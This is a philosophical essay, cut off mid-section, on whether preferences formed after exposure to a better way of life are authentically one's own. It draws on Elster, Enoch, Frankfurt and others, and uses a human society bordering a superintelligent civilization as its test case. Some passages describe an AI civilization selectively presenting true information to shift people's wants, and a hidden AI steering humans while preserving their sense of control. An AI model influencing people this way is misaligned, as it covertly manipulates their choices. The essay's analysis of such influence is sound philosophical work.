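# Are Preferences Still Your Own After You Have Seen a Superior Way of Life?

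## The question, the terms and five test cases

People who learn about another way of life sometimes come to want it. A farmer visits a city and cannot settle at home again. A student from a strict religious household spends a year among unbelievers and drops the plans she arrived with. Philosophers disagree about whether such new wants are the person's own. On one view, she has learned something and now wants what she would have wanted all along had she known. On a rival view, seeing the new life replaced her old want with another and partly made her the person who now asks for it. Moral philosophers and economists who study choice have worked on the question, as have, more recently, researchers studying AI systems that change what their users want.

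The prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, makes the question sharper. Suppose a human-governed society exists beside a superintelligent civilization that has promised to leave it alone. The humans can see or hear how life goes on the other side, and some of them begin to want it. If enough of them leave, the human society shrinks or dissolves without anyone attacking it. Whether the civilization has kept its promise then depends on how those people came to want that life, and on who influenced them.

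### Tegmark's zones

Tegmark (2017), a physicist, describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0*, including one he calls the "libertarian utopia". In this future, Earth has three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot-run factories and computing facilities but no biological life, and all the superintelligent minds live there. Mixed zones contain computers, robots, humans and hybrids of these, including people who have uploaded their minds and feel immortal because they can make backup copies. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. Life there resembles life today, except that people are richer, poverty has mostly gone and most of today's diseases have cures. The small fraction of humans who choose these zones live on what Tegmark calls a "lower and more limited plane of awareness" and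 understand little of what happens elsewhere, but many of them are quite happy.

The AIs in this world keep one rule, which is to protect private property, whether humans or machines own it. The human-only zones exist because groups of humans banded together early on and banned the sale of property there to non-humans. Tegmark doubts that this arrangement would last, because the machines need nothing from the humans and might stop respecting their property. Even if they didn't, they could persuade residents to campaign for a right to sell, and he thinks even a die-hard opponent of the technology might give up some land to save a sick child or gain immortality.

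A sale to a willing buyer violates nobody's property rights, so the residents in Tegmark's scenario could lose their territory without any violation of those rights. A promise not to interfere looks broader than a promise not to steal, but it is hard to say how much broader. Two other scenarios in the same book suggest the range. In one, an AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating a second superintelligence. In the other, an AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, but that still allows it to steer them a great deal.

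### Five people at the border

Consider five residents of the human society.

Ana lives near the border and sees people on the other side who are healthy and do not age. Nobody arranged for her to see them, and they are going about their own business.

Ben asks about them and gets a true answer.

Chloe crosses over, lives there for a month and returns.

Dev watches a display about life on the other side. Everything in it may be accurate, but the civilization chose this display over many others because it predicted that this one would move him.

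Eve sees all of it and stays. She is now discontented with a life she used to like.

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev all ask to leave. Their requests look alike at the border post, but they came about in different ways. No one intended Ana's exposure. Ben started the exchange himself. Chloe lived there for a month, so she knows what the others can only guess at, but the month may also have changed what she cares about, which would make it what philosophers call a transformative experience. Someone set out to make Dev want to leave. Eve is included because a count of departures would miss her, even though she may have lost more than anyone who left.

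### Terms

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a "subjective comparative evaluation". An evaluation differs from a belief about facts. A preference is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "Ben prefers leaving" does not mean that leaving is better. It is comparative because it sets one thing against another, which a plain desire does not. Eve can desire the long healthy life across the border and still prefer, overall, to stay.

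Some preferences are for means to an end. Someone may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents tooth decay. If she stops believing this, she drops the preference, though what she cares about has not changed. A core preference concerns what matters in itself, such as how to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes core preferences, life goals and ways of moving through the world among the things that change when an experience alters who a person is.

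The distinction affects how a preference can be criticized. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that reason can fault a preference only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other preferences. If they are right, objecting to the content of Ana's new core preference is not enough to show that it is a mistake. Other philosophers reject that limit, some because they think preferences are a kind of belief and can be criticized in the same way.

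Exposure means coming to know another way of life by hearing of it, seeing it, trying it or living in it. Ben hears of one, Ana sees one, and Chloe has at least tried one. These are very different amounts of contact, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

Autonomy is governing one's life by desires and judgements that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which cover rational thought, self-control and the absence of serious self-deception, and authenticity conditions, which cover the desires themselves. A desire is authentic when it counts as the person's own. On some accounts this depends on whether she approves of the desire on reflection, and on others it depends on how she acquired it.

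Autonomy also differs from freedom, which concerns the ability to act. A guard who locks the gate takes away Ana's freedom but doesn't change her desires. The display Dev watches doesn't lock the gate, and any damage it does is to his autonomy.

It is hard to decide how strict the standard for owning a preference should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy separates a basic status, which most adults must turn out to have if the concept is to be useful, from an ideal of complete freedom from manipulative and self-distorting influence, which perhaps nobody reaches. A standard that disqualified Ana's wish to leave only because it depends on what she happened to see would probably also disqualify most of what anyone wants, including her earlier wish to stay, which depended on her happening not to have seen the alternative. That earlier wish may even have been an adaptive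 preference, one that had shifted without her noticing to fit the options she had.

Interference is affecting a person's choices or values in a way that wrongs them or breaks a promise to leave them alone. The narrowest reading of the term is based on negative liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes as the absence of obstacles, barriers or constraints. On that reading, nobody has interfered with any of the five, because nobody has blocked or forced anything.

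Few people would be satisfied with that verdict about Dev. Writers on manipulation usually place it between coercion and rational persuasion, but they have not agreed on a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some treat it as hidden influence. This definition fits a surgeon who gets a patient to consent to an operation by quoting a 90% survival rate when a 10% death rate would have put the patient off, but it fits nagging and guilt trips badly because the victim notices both. Accurate information is less suspect than most other kinds of influence, but choosing which accurate information to present may still be manipulative, which is the worry about Dev.

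An act can also meet one half of the definition of interference without meeting the other. A civilization that had promised total silence would break its word by answering Ben, but it is hard to see how a true answer to his own question would wrong him.

### Three questions with separate answers

Each of the five cases raises three questions. Is the new want the person's own? Would satisfying it be good for them? Did someone wrong them by causing it? People often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others, and adding small details to the cases shows why they should not.

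Suppose Ben has long wanted more years for his work, leaves because of the true answer, and then finds the years empty. Satisfying his desire was bad for him, even though the desire was his own and nobody wronged him.

Now suppose Dev had been planning to leave for years and the display only made him leave sooner. He thrives on the other side. His desire to leave was his own and the outcome is good, yet he has a complaint against whoever chose the display for its predicted effect on him. A patient can have the same complaint against the surgeon who framed the odds, even if the operation succeeded and the patient would have agreed anyway.

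Seeing her unageing neighbours may instead have left Ana with an envy that she disowns and wants to be rid of. On accounts that require approval on reflection, a wish to leave that comes from this envy is not authentic. Nobody is to blame for it, and leaving might still do her good, if health is good for people whether or not they pursue it for reasons they respect.

The arguments "she is happier there, so nobody interfered" and "nobody lied to him, so the want is his own" are both bad as they stand. Each needs another premise, which is usually the very point in dispute.

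### Superior by whose standard?

Calling the life across the border "superior" presupposes a standard for what is good for the five people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes three views of welfare, one material, one based on wishes and one based on mental states, and the ranking of the two societies depends on which view is used.

If welfare consists of material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, the civilization clearly does better. Critics object that this view puts possessions above higher values and gives no clear way to weigh one material good against another.

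If welfare is a mental state such as happiness or satisfaction, the contented residents of Tegmark's human-only zones may be as well off as anyone. On this view, Eve's welfare has fallen, though her house, food and health have not changed. The standing objection is that the view makes it too easy to accept arrangements under which people are happy despite being oppressed or deprived.

If welfare is the satisfaction of wishes, the answer depends on which wishes count, and Chloe's month away changed the wishes by which we would judge her welfare. The human society may be the better place for her according to her earlier wishes but not according to those she came back with. Defenders of the view often reply that the relevant preferences are those a person would have after calm and thorough deliberation, with full information and no errors of reasoning. There seems to be no easy way to work out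 what those would be for a given person.

People also have preferences about things other than their own welfare. Someone may stay out of loyalty to her parents, a tradition or the idea of human self-government, even though she grants that she would live better elsewhere. Her staying is then no evidence that the human society is better for her. It is safest to call the other life "superior" only in particular respects that nearly everyone on the human side already values, such as health and length of life. Calling it better overall needs an argument.

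### A change of belief and a change of values

A person can switch from staying to leaving in two different ways, which a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose staying is worth 50 to her, while leaving is worth 100 if it goes well and 20 if it does not. The value of leaving is then the average of 100 and 20, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is.

Ben at first thinks leaving has a 0.1 chance of going well. Its expected value to him is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so he stays. The true answer raises his estimate of that chance to 0.7. Leaving now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so he asks to go. The values he assigns to a good outcome, a bad outcome and staying have not changed.

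Ana forms no new belief about how leaving would go for her. She puts the chance at 0.2 throughout, which makes leaving worth 36. But her own life now looks poorer next to what she sees across the border, and the worth of staying drops from 50 to 30, so she also asks to go. The same process doesn't always lead someone to leave. If Eve also puts the chance at 0.2, and comparison lowers the worth of staying to 40, she stays but is worse off by her own reckoning.

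| | Chance that leaving goes well | Worth of leaving | Worth of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, before | 0.1 | 28 | 50 | stay |
| Ben, after | 0.7 | 76 | 50 | leave |
| Ana, before | 0.2 | 36 | 50 | stay |
| Ana, after | 0.2 | 36 | 30 | leave |
| Eve, before | 0.2 | 36 | 50 | stay |
| Eve, after | 0.2 | 36 | 40 | stay |

Economists and decision theorists use "preference" in ways that can hide this difference. Manski (2004) points out in *Measuring Expectations* that in applied economics the word usually means a ranking of outcomes. Decision theorists often use it to mean a ranking of actions. Ben has reversed his ranking of actions without changing his ranking of outcomes.

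The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formally modeled this kind of change in 1977. In his model, each complete way the world might be has a fixed value for the agent, and the worth of an option is the probability-weighted average value of the worlds in which she takes it. When she learns something, the probabilities change but the values of the worlds do not. The model describes Ben well, but it cannot describe Ana if the value she attaches to a world in which she stays has itself fallen.

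This difference affects what each of them could be asked to justify. Ben's new choice follows from his old values and a new belief, so we can check the choice by checking the belief. If leaving does go well seven times in ten, his former self would have made the same choice if he had known this. Ana has no new belief about leaving to check, and her former self would have stayed even if told everything she now believes about leaving.

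An observer at the border post sees only that each of them used to stay and now asks to leave. Write *p* for the believed chance of success and *s* for the worth of staying. A person leaves when 20 + 80*p* is greater than *s*. A departure therefore tells the observer that this inequality holds, and a great many pairs of *p* and *s* satisfy it. Nor must the cause be one or the other. Let *p* rise from 0.2 to 0.3 while *s* falls from 50 to 40. Leaving is now worth 44 and the person goes, though either change without the other would have left her at home. (A real observer would not know the 100 and the 20 either, which makes matters worse.)

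The economist Manski showed how easily this misleads researchers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of a sum of money, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski worked through six imaginary types of proposer, combining two sets of values (selfish, or equally concerned with both players' payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two selfish types who do so because they expect the other player to reject anything less. He found a similar problem in studies of schooling, where a researcher who makes the wrong assumption about how young people form their expectations can wrongly conclude that they do not care about the returns to education.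 Someone watching the border could likewise attribute a change in behavior to new values when it came only from new information, or the reverse.

Observing more choices would help somewhat. Suppose Ben and Ana can either stay put or move to another human town that is worth 40 to each of them. Ben refuses, because staying is still worth 50 to him, and Ana accepts. But the test works only if the observer knows that the town is worth 40, and the sight of the border may well have made every human town look poorer. Manski's remedy is to ask people directly for the probabilities they have in mind, which would separate Ben's 0.7 from Ana's 0.2 if both answered honestly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about AI systems built to infer what people want from what they do. Without some such extra evidence, even a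 rule of favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences, since that hypothesis can fit the same behaviour.

Some economists would say that Ana's case is another version of Ben's. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fashion, addiction, habit and the effects of marketing only look like changes in preference. In their view, people's preferences stay the same while their information, prices or income change. As a result, economists largely stopped discussing preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives two reasons to doubt this view. Formal models in which only beliefs change hold under fairly strong restrictions, and most people can recall changes in themselves that it would be strange to describe as new information.

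Yet the redescription is hard to dismiss in Ana's case. She might say that staying used to be worth 50 to her and no longer is, or equally that it was never worth 50 and she had nothing to compare it with until she looked across the border. Asking her for the odds of a successful departure will not show which account is true, because she gives 0.2 either way, and she may not know the answer herself.

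## Adaptive preferences before and after contact

One appealing account of Ana is that she was content because she had so little to choose from, and that seeing the border freed her. To judge it, we need to know what is wrong with a preference that has adapted to the available options. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the early 1980s.

### The fox and the grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preference". *Sour Grapes* (Elster 1982), an essay he expanded into a book the next year, starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does not reduce his welfare, because he does not want them. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting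 the grapes only because he thought he could not have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him.

In Elster's explanation, wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, so the mind relieves the tension by placing less value on whatever is out of reach. He calls this a causal process that takes place "behind my back", and nobody has to arrange it. Rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but in his view the subjects adapt because they could not bear the frustration.

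He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change her wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists advised. A character planner usually learns to value what she has, while someone who adapts tends to devalue what she lacks and often ends up wanting less than she could get. Elster's example is a man who misses a promotion. He has adapted if he decides that the top job was never worth having. If he decides that his superiors fear his ability, he is engaging in wishful thinking, because he has misread the situation rather than revalued the job. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows, he is planning his character.

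Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning in practice by whether the change in preference is reversible. He considers a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it once he has moved. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has only got used to the city, but will not by itself restore it if he has learned what city life is like. Elster grants that the test is imperfect, since addictions can be hard to reverse and people can sometimes unlearn things.

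### Did industrialisation make people better off?

Elster tests his objection to utilitarianism on Britain between 1750 and 1850. Historians had argued about wages, mortality and employment, but he asks what would follow if industry had raised people's wants faster than it met them. He compares pre-industrial society, the industrial society that replaced it, and a possible third society in which the benefits of industry go further. He gives only the order in which people would rank the three, so the numbers below are invented to fit his conditions.

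| Total satisfaction | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | More industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| By industrial wants | 30 | 55 | 80 |

Before industry arrives, people have the life they most want, and their satisfaction is 70. Afterwards it is 55. They long for a life that would bring it to 80, and would be miserable, at 30, if they had to go back to their old one.

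A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say which life is better, because each is better by the wants of the people living it. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction compares 70 with 55 and has to conclude that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. He thinks the new wants freed people from adaptation and so made them more autonomous, and that a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who wrote that the older existence, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings".

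Elster admits a gap in the argument, because frustration can come from inflated hopes as well as from higher wants. A study of American soldiers found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought frequent promotion had raised hopes too high. Elster suggests that these soldiers may instead have stopped adapting to a low rank. A utilitarian could perhaps ignore frustration from irrational hopes, but could hardly ignore frustration from wanting more, and Elster sees no simple way to separate the two.

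Brian Barry, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1983, complained that hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences the comparison uses. That problem does not arise at the border, because Ana is the same woman before and after. But another of his objections does apply there. Elster seems to measure satisfaction by the absence of unsatisfied wants, and Barry asks why we should not count the satisfied ones instead. Eve still has everything she used to enjoy wanting and having, plus some new wants that she cannot satisfy, so she may have lost nothing if we count only satisfied wants.

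### Where the fault lies

Barry also asked why adaptation should count as irrational. Most people acquire a taste for what they can get and lose it for what they can't, and he suggested calling this "non-rational but fortunate". Elster had no full answer, because he never defined autonomy. He treated it as whatever remains after we remove the desires with bad causes, so he could not use it to explain what makes a cause bad.

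Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to supply the explanation. The fault cannot be that adaptation is a causal process, since character planning has causes too. It cannot be that adaptation is unconscious, because hunger and tiredness also produce desires without planning, and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. Agreement with a person's preferences about her own preferences is not enough to make a preference autonomous either. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife who suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes because she desires to have only obedient desires, and that second desire is the suspicious one.

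Colburn instead blames covert influence, which explains a person's commitment only while it stays hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and viewers come to want ice cream, believing they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find some other reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox cannot keep believing that the grapes are sour once he knows he believes it only because he can't reach them. Character planning does not depend on hidden influence. Most unnoticed causes are not covert in this sense either, because the preference would survive their discovery. Colburn concedes that his account will persuade only those who share his view of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision.

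Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts by narrowing what counts as an adaptive preference. Suppose a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy over law. This choice does not show an adaptive preference, because she always ranked philosophy above law. Her preference would be adaptive only if she came to rank philosophy above composing, even supposing that she could have composed. Enoch thinks she would then have changed her mind for the wrong kind of reason, a bit like someone who believes that the number of stars is even because he was paid to believe it. She would benefit from holding the preference, but that benefit is unrelated to the merits of composing. He argues that this makes the preference irrational in one respect but no less her own.

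Enoch argues that a preference is less one's own when injustice is among its causes. His main case is a woman in a highly conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can have more than they need. She approves of this preference wholeheartedly. He takes her approval as a sign of how deep the oppression goes, because a social order that violates her rights has shaped what she wants. The content of the preference does not disqualify it, since a woman who made the same sacrifice out of love, in a place where nobody expected it, might be fully autonomous.

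An injustice in a preference's history does not always stop the preference from being the person's own. Someone locked in a room for years with a piano may come to love playing, and Enoch thinks this love is the captive's own despite the kidnapping. He admits that he cannot state which causal routes matter. He also allows that a person can later make a tainted preference her own by endorsing it. On this view, the fox's preference not to have the grapes is his own, unless the grapes belonged to him and were taken away.

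On Enoch's account, if Ana was content to grow old because everyone grows old, nobody wronged her and her contentment has no defect of this kind. But if her government had hidden the truth about the border from people who had a right to know it, their contentment would be less their own. A government that censored news to protect its citizens' way of life would therefore weaken the best argument for protecting it, which is that they really wanted it.

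Other philosophers look less at how a preference arose and more at whether the person can live well with it. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who judge a society by what its members are able to do and be, object that adaptive preferences lead people away from things that are objectively good. Serene Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* makes this approach more exact by focusing on preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would not expect her to have in better conditions. The hungry woman's preference fits this description, but Ana's earlier contentment probably does not, since she had food, health and a home. It might fit if growing old is itself a failure to flourish.

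Nussbaum observes that children wish they could fly, while adults accept that they can't. She regards this acceptance as adaptive and thinks we are better off for it. Ageing used to be a similar limit, shared by every human. Once people across the border have stopped ageing, it is no longer obvious that the comparison holds, and residents who agree about everything else may disagree about whether a flourishing life now includes escaping ageing.

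Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, the reason cannot be that they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic. The accounts above lend him some support, because Colburn, Enoch and Khader each identify a fault that could exist without any adaptation to a lack of options, as the ice cream case shows. Eftekhari, in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies that some adapted preferences contain a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons they give. For example, a resident might once have used "a full life" to mean one with time for everything she cared about, and now use it to mean one that ends on schedule, without noticing the change. Even if Eftekhari is right, someone would have to find that error in Ana's reasoning before using it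 against her.

### The case for adapting

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends one kind of adaptation outright, which he calls Hellenistic after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person adapts in this way when she loses a desire because it was making her unhappy and had little prospect of fulfilment. She need not believe anything false about its object. Breakey thinks critics have lumped this together with other psychological changes. The fox comes to believe something false about the grapes. Someone else may work up a disgust for what she cannot have, which hides a desire she still has. A person beaten down by failure may keep her desire but conclude that what she wants does not matter to anyone.

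The main argument for giving up hopeless desires is that doing so makes people happier. Hopeless desires bring disappointment and anxiety, can be unpleasant simply to have, and compete with desires that a person could fulfil. Breakey also argues that adaptation is often more autonomous than Elster allowed, because much of it lies between blind habit and Stoic discipline. For example, someone who burns old photographs to get over a former lover has some idea of what he is doing. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) similarly holds that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the test is the person's own appraisal of the preference.

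Breakey's distinctions lead us to expect different effects from contact. If Ana had hidden a desire for a longer life behind scorn, the scorn should fade soon after long life becomes available to her, and she may admit that she wanted it all along. If she had lost the desire, seeing people who do not age need not bring it back. So we cannot assume that a resident who sees long life across the border and shows no interest is in denial.

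Still, the reasons for adapting can stop applying. Giving up the wish to live for centuries was sensible when the wish could only make people miserable. A resident who gave it up for that reason has grounds to reconsider now that others live that long, though she may since have found better reasons for not wanting it.

### The liberation argument

The thought that the border freed Ana can be set out as an argument:

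1. Before contact, her contentment was fitted to a narrow set of options.
2. Contentment of that kind has little authority over how she should live.
3. Exposure widened her set of options.
4. So her new want is more authentic than her old contentment.

Elster would accept something close to the first premise as a matter of likelihood, since he thinks people adapt more easily when they have few options. But a person with few options can like one of them without having adapted. Adaptation is also a response to the belief that something is out of reach, as when the fox sees grapes he cannot get. A resident who had never imagined life without ageing had not turned against it, and her problem, if she had one, was ignorance. Ignorance may also weaken a preference's authority, but information can correct it without showing that she had deceived herself.

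Ana was not ignorant in this way. Even before contact, she valued leaving successfully above staying, but she stayed because she thought she was unlikely to succeed. She did not devalue leaving because it seemed out of reach. On Enoch's definition, she was choosing the best option she thought she had, as the teenager did when she chose philosophy over law. If anything had adapted, it was the value she placed on staying.

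The second premise is too broad. Adapted contentment loses authority if its cause was covert or unjust, or if the contentment harms the person, but it may have none of these faults. Even a preference with a bad history can deserve respect. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she loves the game, and banning her from playing would harm her whatever her parents did.

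The third premise is stronger than it looks. Elster uses "free to do something" in a sense that includes knowing that one is free to do it. In that sense, news of an open gate adds an option for Ana, even if she could have walked across the border at any time. Elster also offers the best support for the whole argument. He reasons that if someone wants to do a thing and is free either to do it or not, then necessity did not shape the want. Ana's wish to leave after contact passes this test.

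So does any neighbour's wish to stay, if she knows that she could go. To that extent, the liberation argument favours choices made after contact over choices made before it, but it does not favour leaving over staying. The premise can also be false. If the civilization admits only a few newcomers, most residents see its way of life but gain no new option. If many people leave, those who stay may find that the life they preferred is disappearing, because a village school or a choir needs a certain number of people.

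Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion follows only if the new want is sounder than the old one, and it might not be. Elster describes counteradaptive preferences, which are preferences for whatever is out of reach, as when someone prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. He takes an extreme case from the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a person holds amounts of two goods and always wants more of whichever he has less of. The person moves from (1/2, 3/2) to (3/4, 1/2), then to (1/4, 3/4), then to (3/8, 1/4). Each trade raises the scarcer good by half and cuts the other to a third. He welcomes every trade, but after three of them he has less of both goods than at the start. If Ana wants the other life because it is not hers, she may stop wanting it soon after she arrives.

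The new want may instead be an adaptation to abundance. Elster suspected adaptation even when a person has many options, if the best thing she can have is also the best thing she can think of. An emigrant who lacks nothing across the border fits that description fairly well. Elster also believed that the pursuit of material welfare eventually stops liberating people and enslaves them to "addictive preferences". He placed that point somewhere after early industrialisation but did not say where, so a superintelligent civilization is more likely to have reached it than an early industrial one.

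### The symmetry problem

Suppose, then, that living in either the human society or the other one produces a taste for it. Elster discussed this problem using the example of a labourer. He concluded that if time in the city makes people prefer the city and time in the country makes them prefer the country, an argument that relies on the later preference gives us no reason to bother with preferences at all. Likewise, if being a product of her surroundings discredits either Ana's old contentment or her new want, it discredits both.

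Elster's one formal test has the same limitation. He proposed, tentatively, that when a person's options change, no two things should swap places in her ranking. Ties may form or break, but a strict preference should not reverse. He imagines a man who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and who once inside ranks being a guard above even freedom. The swap is a sign that something has gone wrong. But the test applies to the two rankings as a pair, and it does not pick out the faulty one. In the camp we have no doubt which ranking to distrust, because we already know what guards do. Ana has also swapped two options, and in her case we have no such knowledge to fall back on. (Ben's swap would fail too, although all he did was learn something, so the test needs an exception for learning.)

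To rank Ana's two attitudes, we need some fact about them besides how well they fit her surroundings, such as whether she learned anything. We could imagine moving her inland and closing the border. If her old life still looks poor to her years later, that is some evidence that she learned something. If she drifts back to her old contentment, the result is ambiguous. She may have wanted the other life only because she could see it, or she may have learned something true about it and then adapted to losing access to it, as the fox did.

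Colburn's account suggests asking whether Ana could keep each attitude if she knew its cause. She can say "I want to leave because their health makes my life look poor" and still want to leave. It may be harder for her to say "I accepted ageing only because I thought nothing could be done about it" and still accept it. If so, there is a better case for calling her new want her own. But a neighbour who accepts ageing because she thinks each generation should make room for the next could know that this is why and still accept it. And a man might say he wants more years for his work when he really cannot stand being outlived by the people next door. His new want has a covert cause, so the liberation argument could be sound for Ana but not for him. On Enoch's account, we would have to ask whether anyone wronged Ana, either by keeping her content or by unsettling her.

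Eve is harder to classify. She ranked staying above leaving before contact and still does, but she also wants something that staying cannot give her. Elster takes signs like these as evidence that a person has been released from adaptation. If he is right about Eve, the event that made her unhappy also made her more autonomous. But she too valued a successful departure above staying even before contact, which suggests that there was little adaptation to release her from. Inflated hopes don't explain her discontent either, since she still thinks success is unlikely. Comparison may simply have spoiled something she had good reason to like. Her discontent doesn't settle which account is correct, but if comparison is the explanation, contact made her unhappy without freeing her from anything.

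## What makes a desire a person's own

If adapting to narrow options does not by itself discredit a preference, we still need to know what distinguishes Ana's own desires from those that merely occur in her. Philosophers have looked for the difference in her present attitude to the desire, how she acquired it, what she desires, and the society around her. Most of them were writing about free will, moral responsibility or oppression, so their accounts need some adjustment to apply to the border case.

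### Approving of what moves you

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug (a first-order desire) and also wants the craving not to move him (a second-order one). According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt's view is that the addict's will is not free when he takes the drug, because it is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt later held that a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it wholeheartedly, meaning that she wants it to move her and has no reservations about it.

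Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view but added a condition he called procedural independence. The person must have reached her approval without influences that subvert her critical faculties, such as hypnotic suggestion or subliminal messages. Colburn (2015) points out in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that Dworkin conceded he had no general account of which influences subvert those faculties and which improve them.

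On Frankfurt's account, Ana's wish to leave is her own if she approves of having it, and Ben's wish easily meets this condition. Suppose Eve wishes she had never looked across the border and would take a pill to stop longing for what she saw. Her longing is then like an addict's unwanted craving and does not count as her own.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he sees no good in doing so, not even a small good outweighed by other considerations. Watson also contrasts a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. The celibate gives up something of value, whereas the other man would not consider losing his inclinations a loss and is estranged from his own desire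 in a way the celibate is not.

We cannot tell which kind a desire is from its object. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating or because she wants to be well nourished, and Watson distinguishes these desires by her reason for wanting to eat. For Ana, the worth of staying fell from 50 to 30, but that fall could measure different things. If she now thinks her life at home is worth less, her wish to leave rests on her values. If she still thinks it is worth 50 but cannot stop looking over the border, her wish goes against her values.

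### When the approval has changed too

Now suppose the display Dev watched changed both what he wants and what he thinks is worth wanting. He wants to leave, is glad that he wants it, and judges life over there to be better. He meets both Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions, and the more thoroughly the display changed him, the more easily he meets them. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, describes the same difficulty in the case of a man who was recently brainwashed into thinking that a heinous deed is the best course of action. The man may also want his desire to do it to prevail, but many people would still say that he did not act freely.

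Frankfurt accepted the consequence. He wrote in 2002 that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then for the purposes of moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". He also required the desire to fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. In 1971 he had left a little more room for doubt. He allowed that a person may feel the lack of a free will when he realises that the match between his will and his second-order wishes is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Dev might well feel this if he found out about the display.

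One response is to test the approval as well. But if a desire needs approval from a second-order attitude, that attitude seems to need approval from a third-order one, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy adds that there is little reason to trust higher-order attitudes more than lower ones. Higher-order attitudes are often rationalisations, and oppression can shape them too, as it may have for the wife who wanted only obedient desires.

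According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried two ways of stopping the regress. He appealed first to a person's decisive commitments and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. Neither helps with Dev, since a skilful display could make him both decisive and satisfied with his motives. We could look for an attitude that nobody can disown. The only plausible candidate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) is the desire to govern oneself. But if everyone has that desire whenever they act, they also have it when someone is manipulating them, so having it doesn't show that they are governing themselves.

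Approval may not be necessary either. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who concludes that she has an overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing so. If she keeps the child despite this conclusion, it would be odd to say that the desire she acted on was not hers. Likewise, a resident who thinks he owes it to his neighbours to stay may leave anyway and be ashamed of himself, even though the desire he acted on is entirely his own.

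### How the desire came about

Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, distinguishes two ways of answering the regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman look for a structure among the person's attitudes that would end it. Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele look at how she came to have those attitudes.

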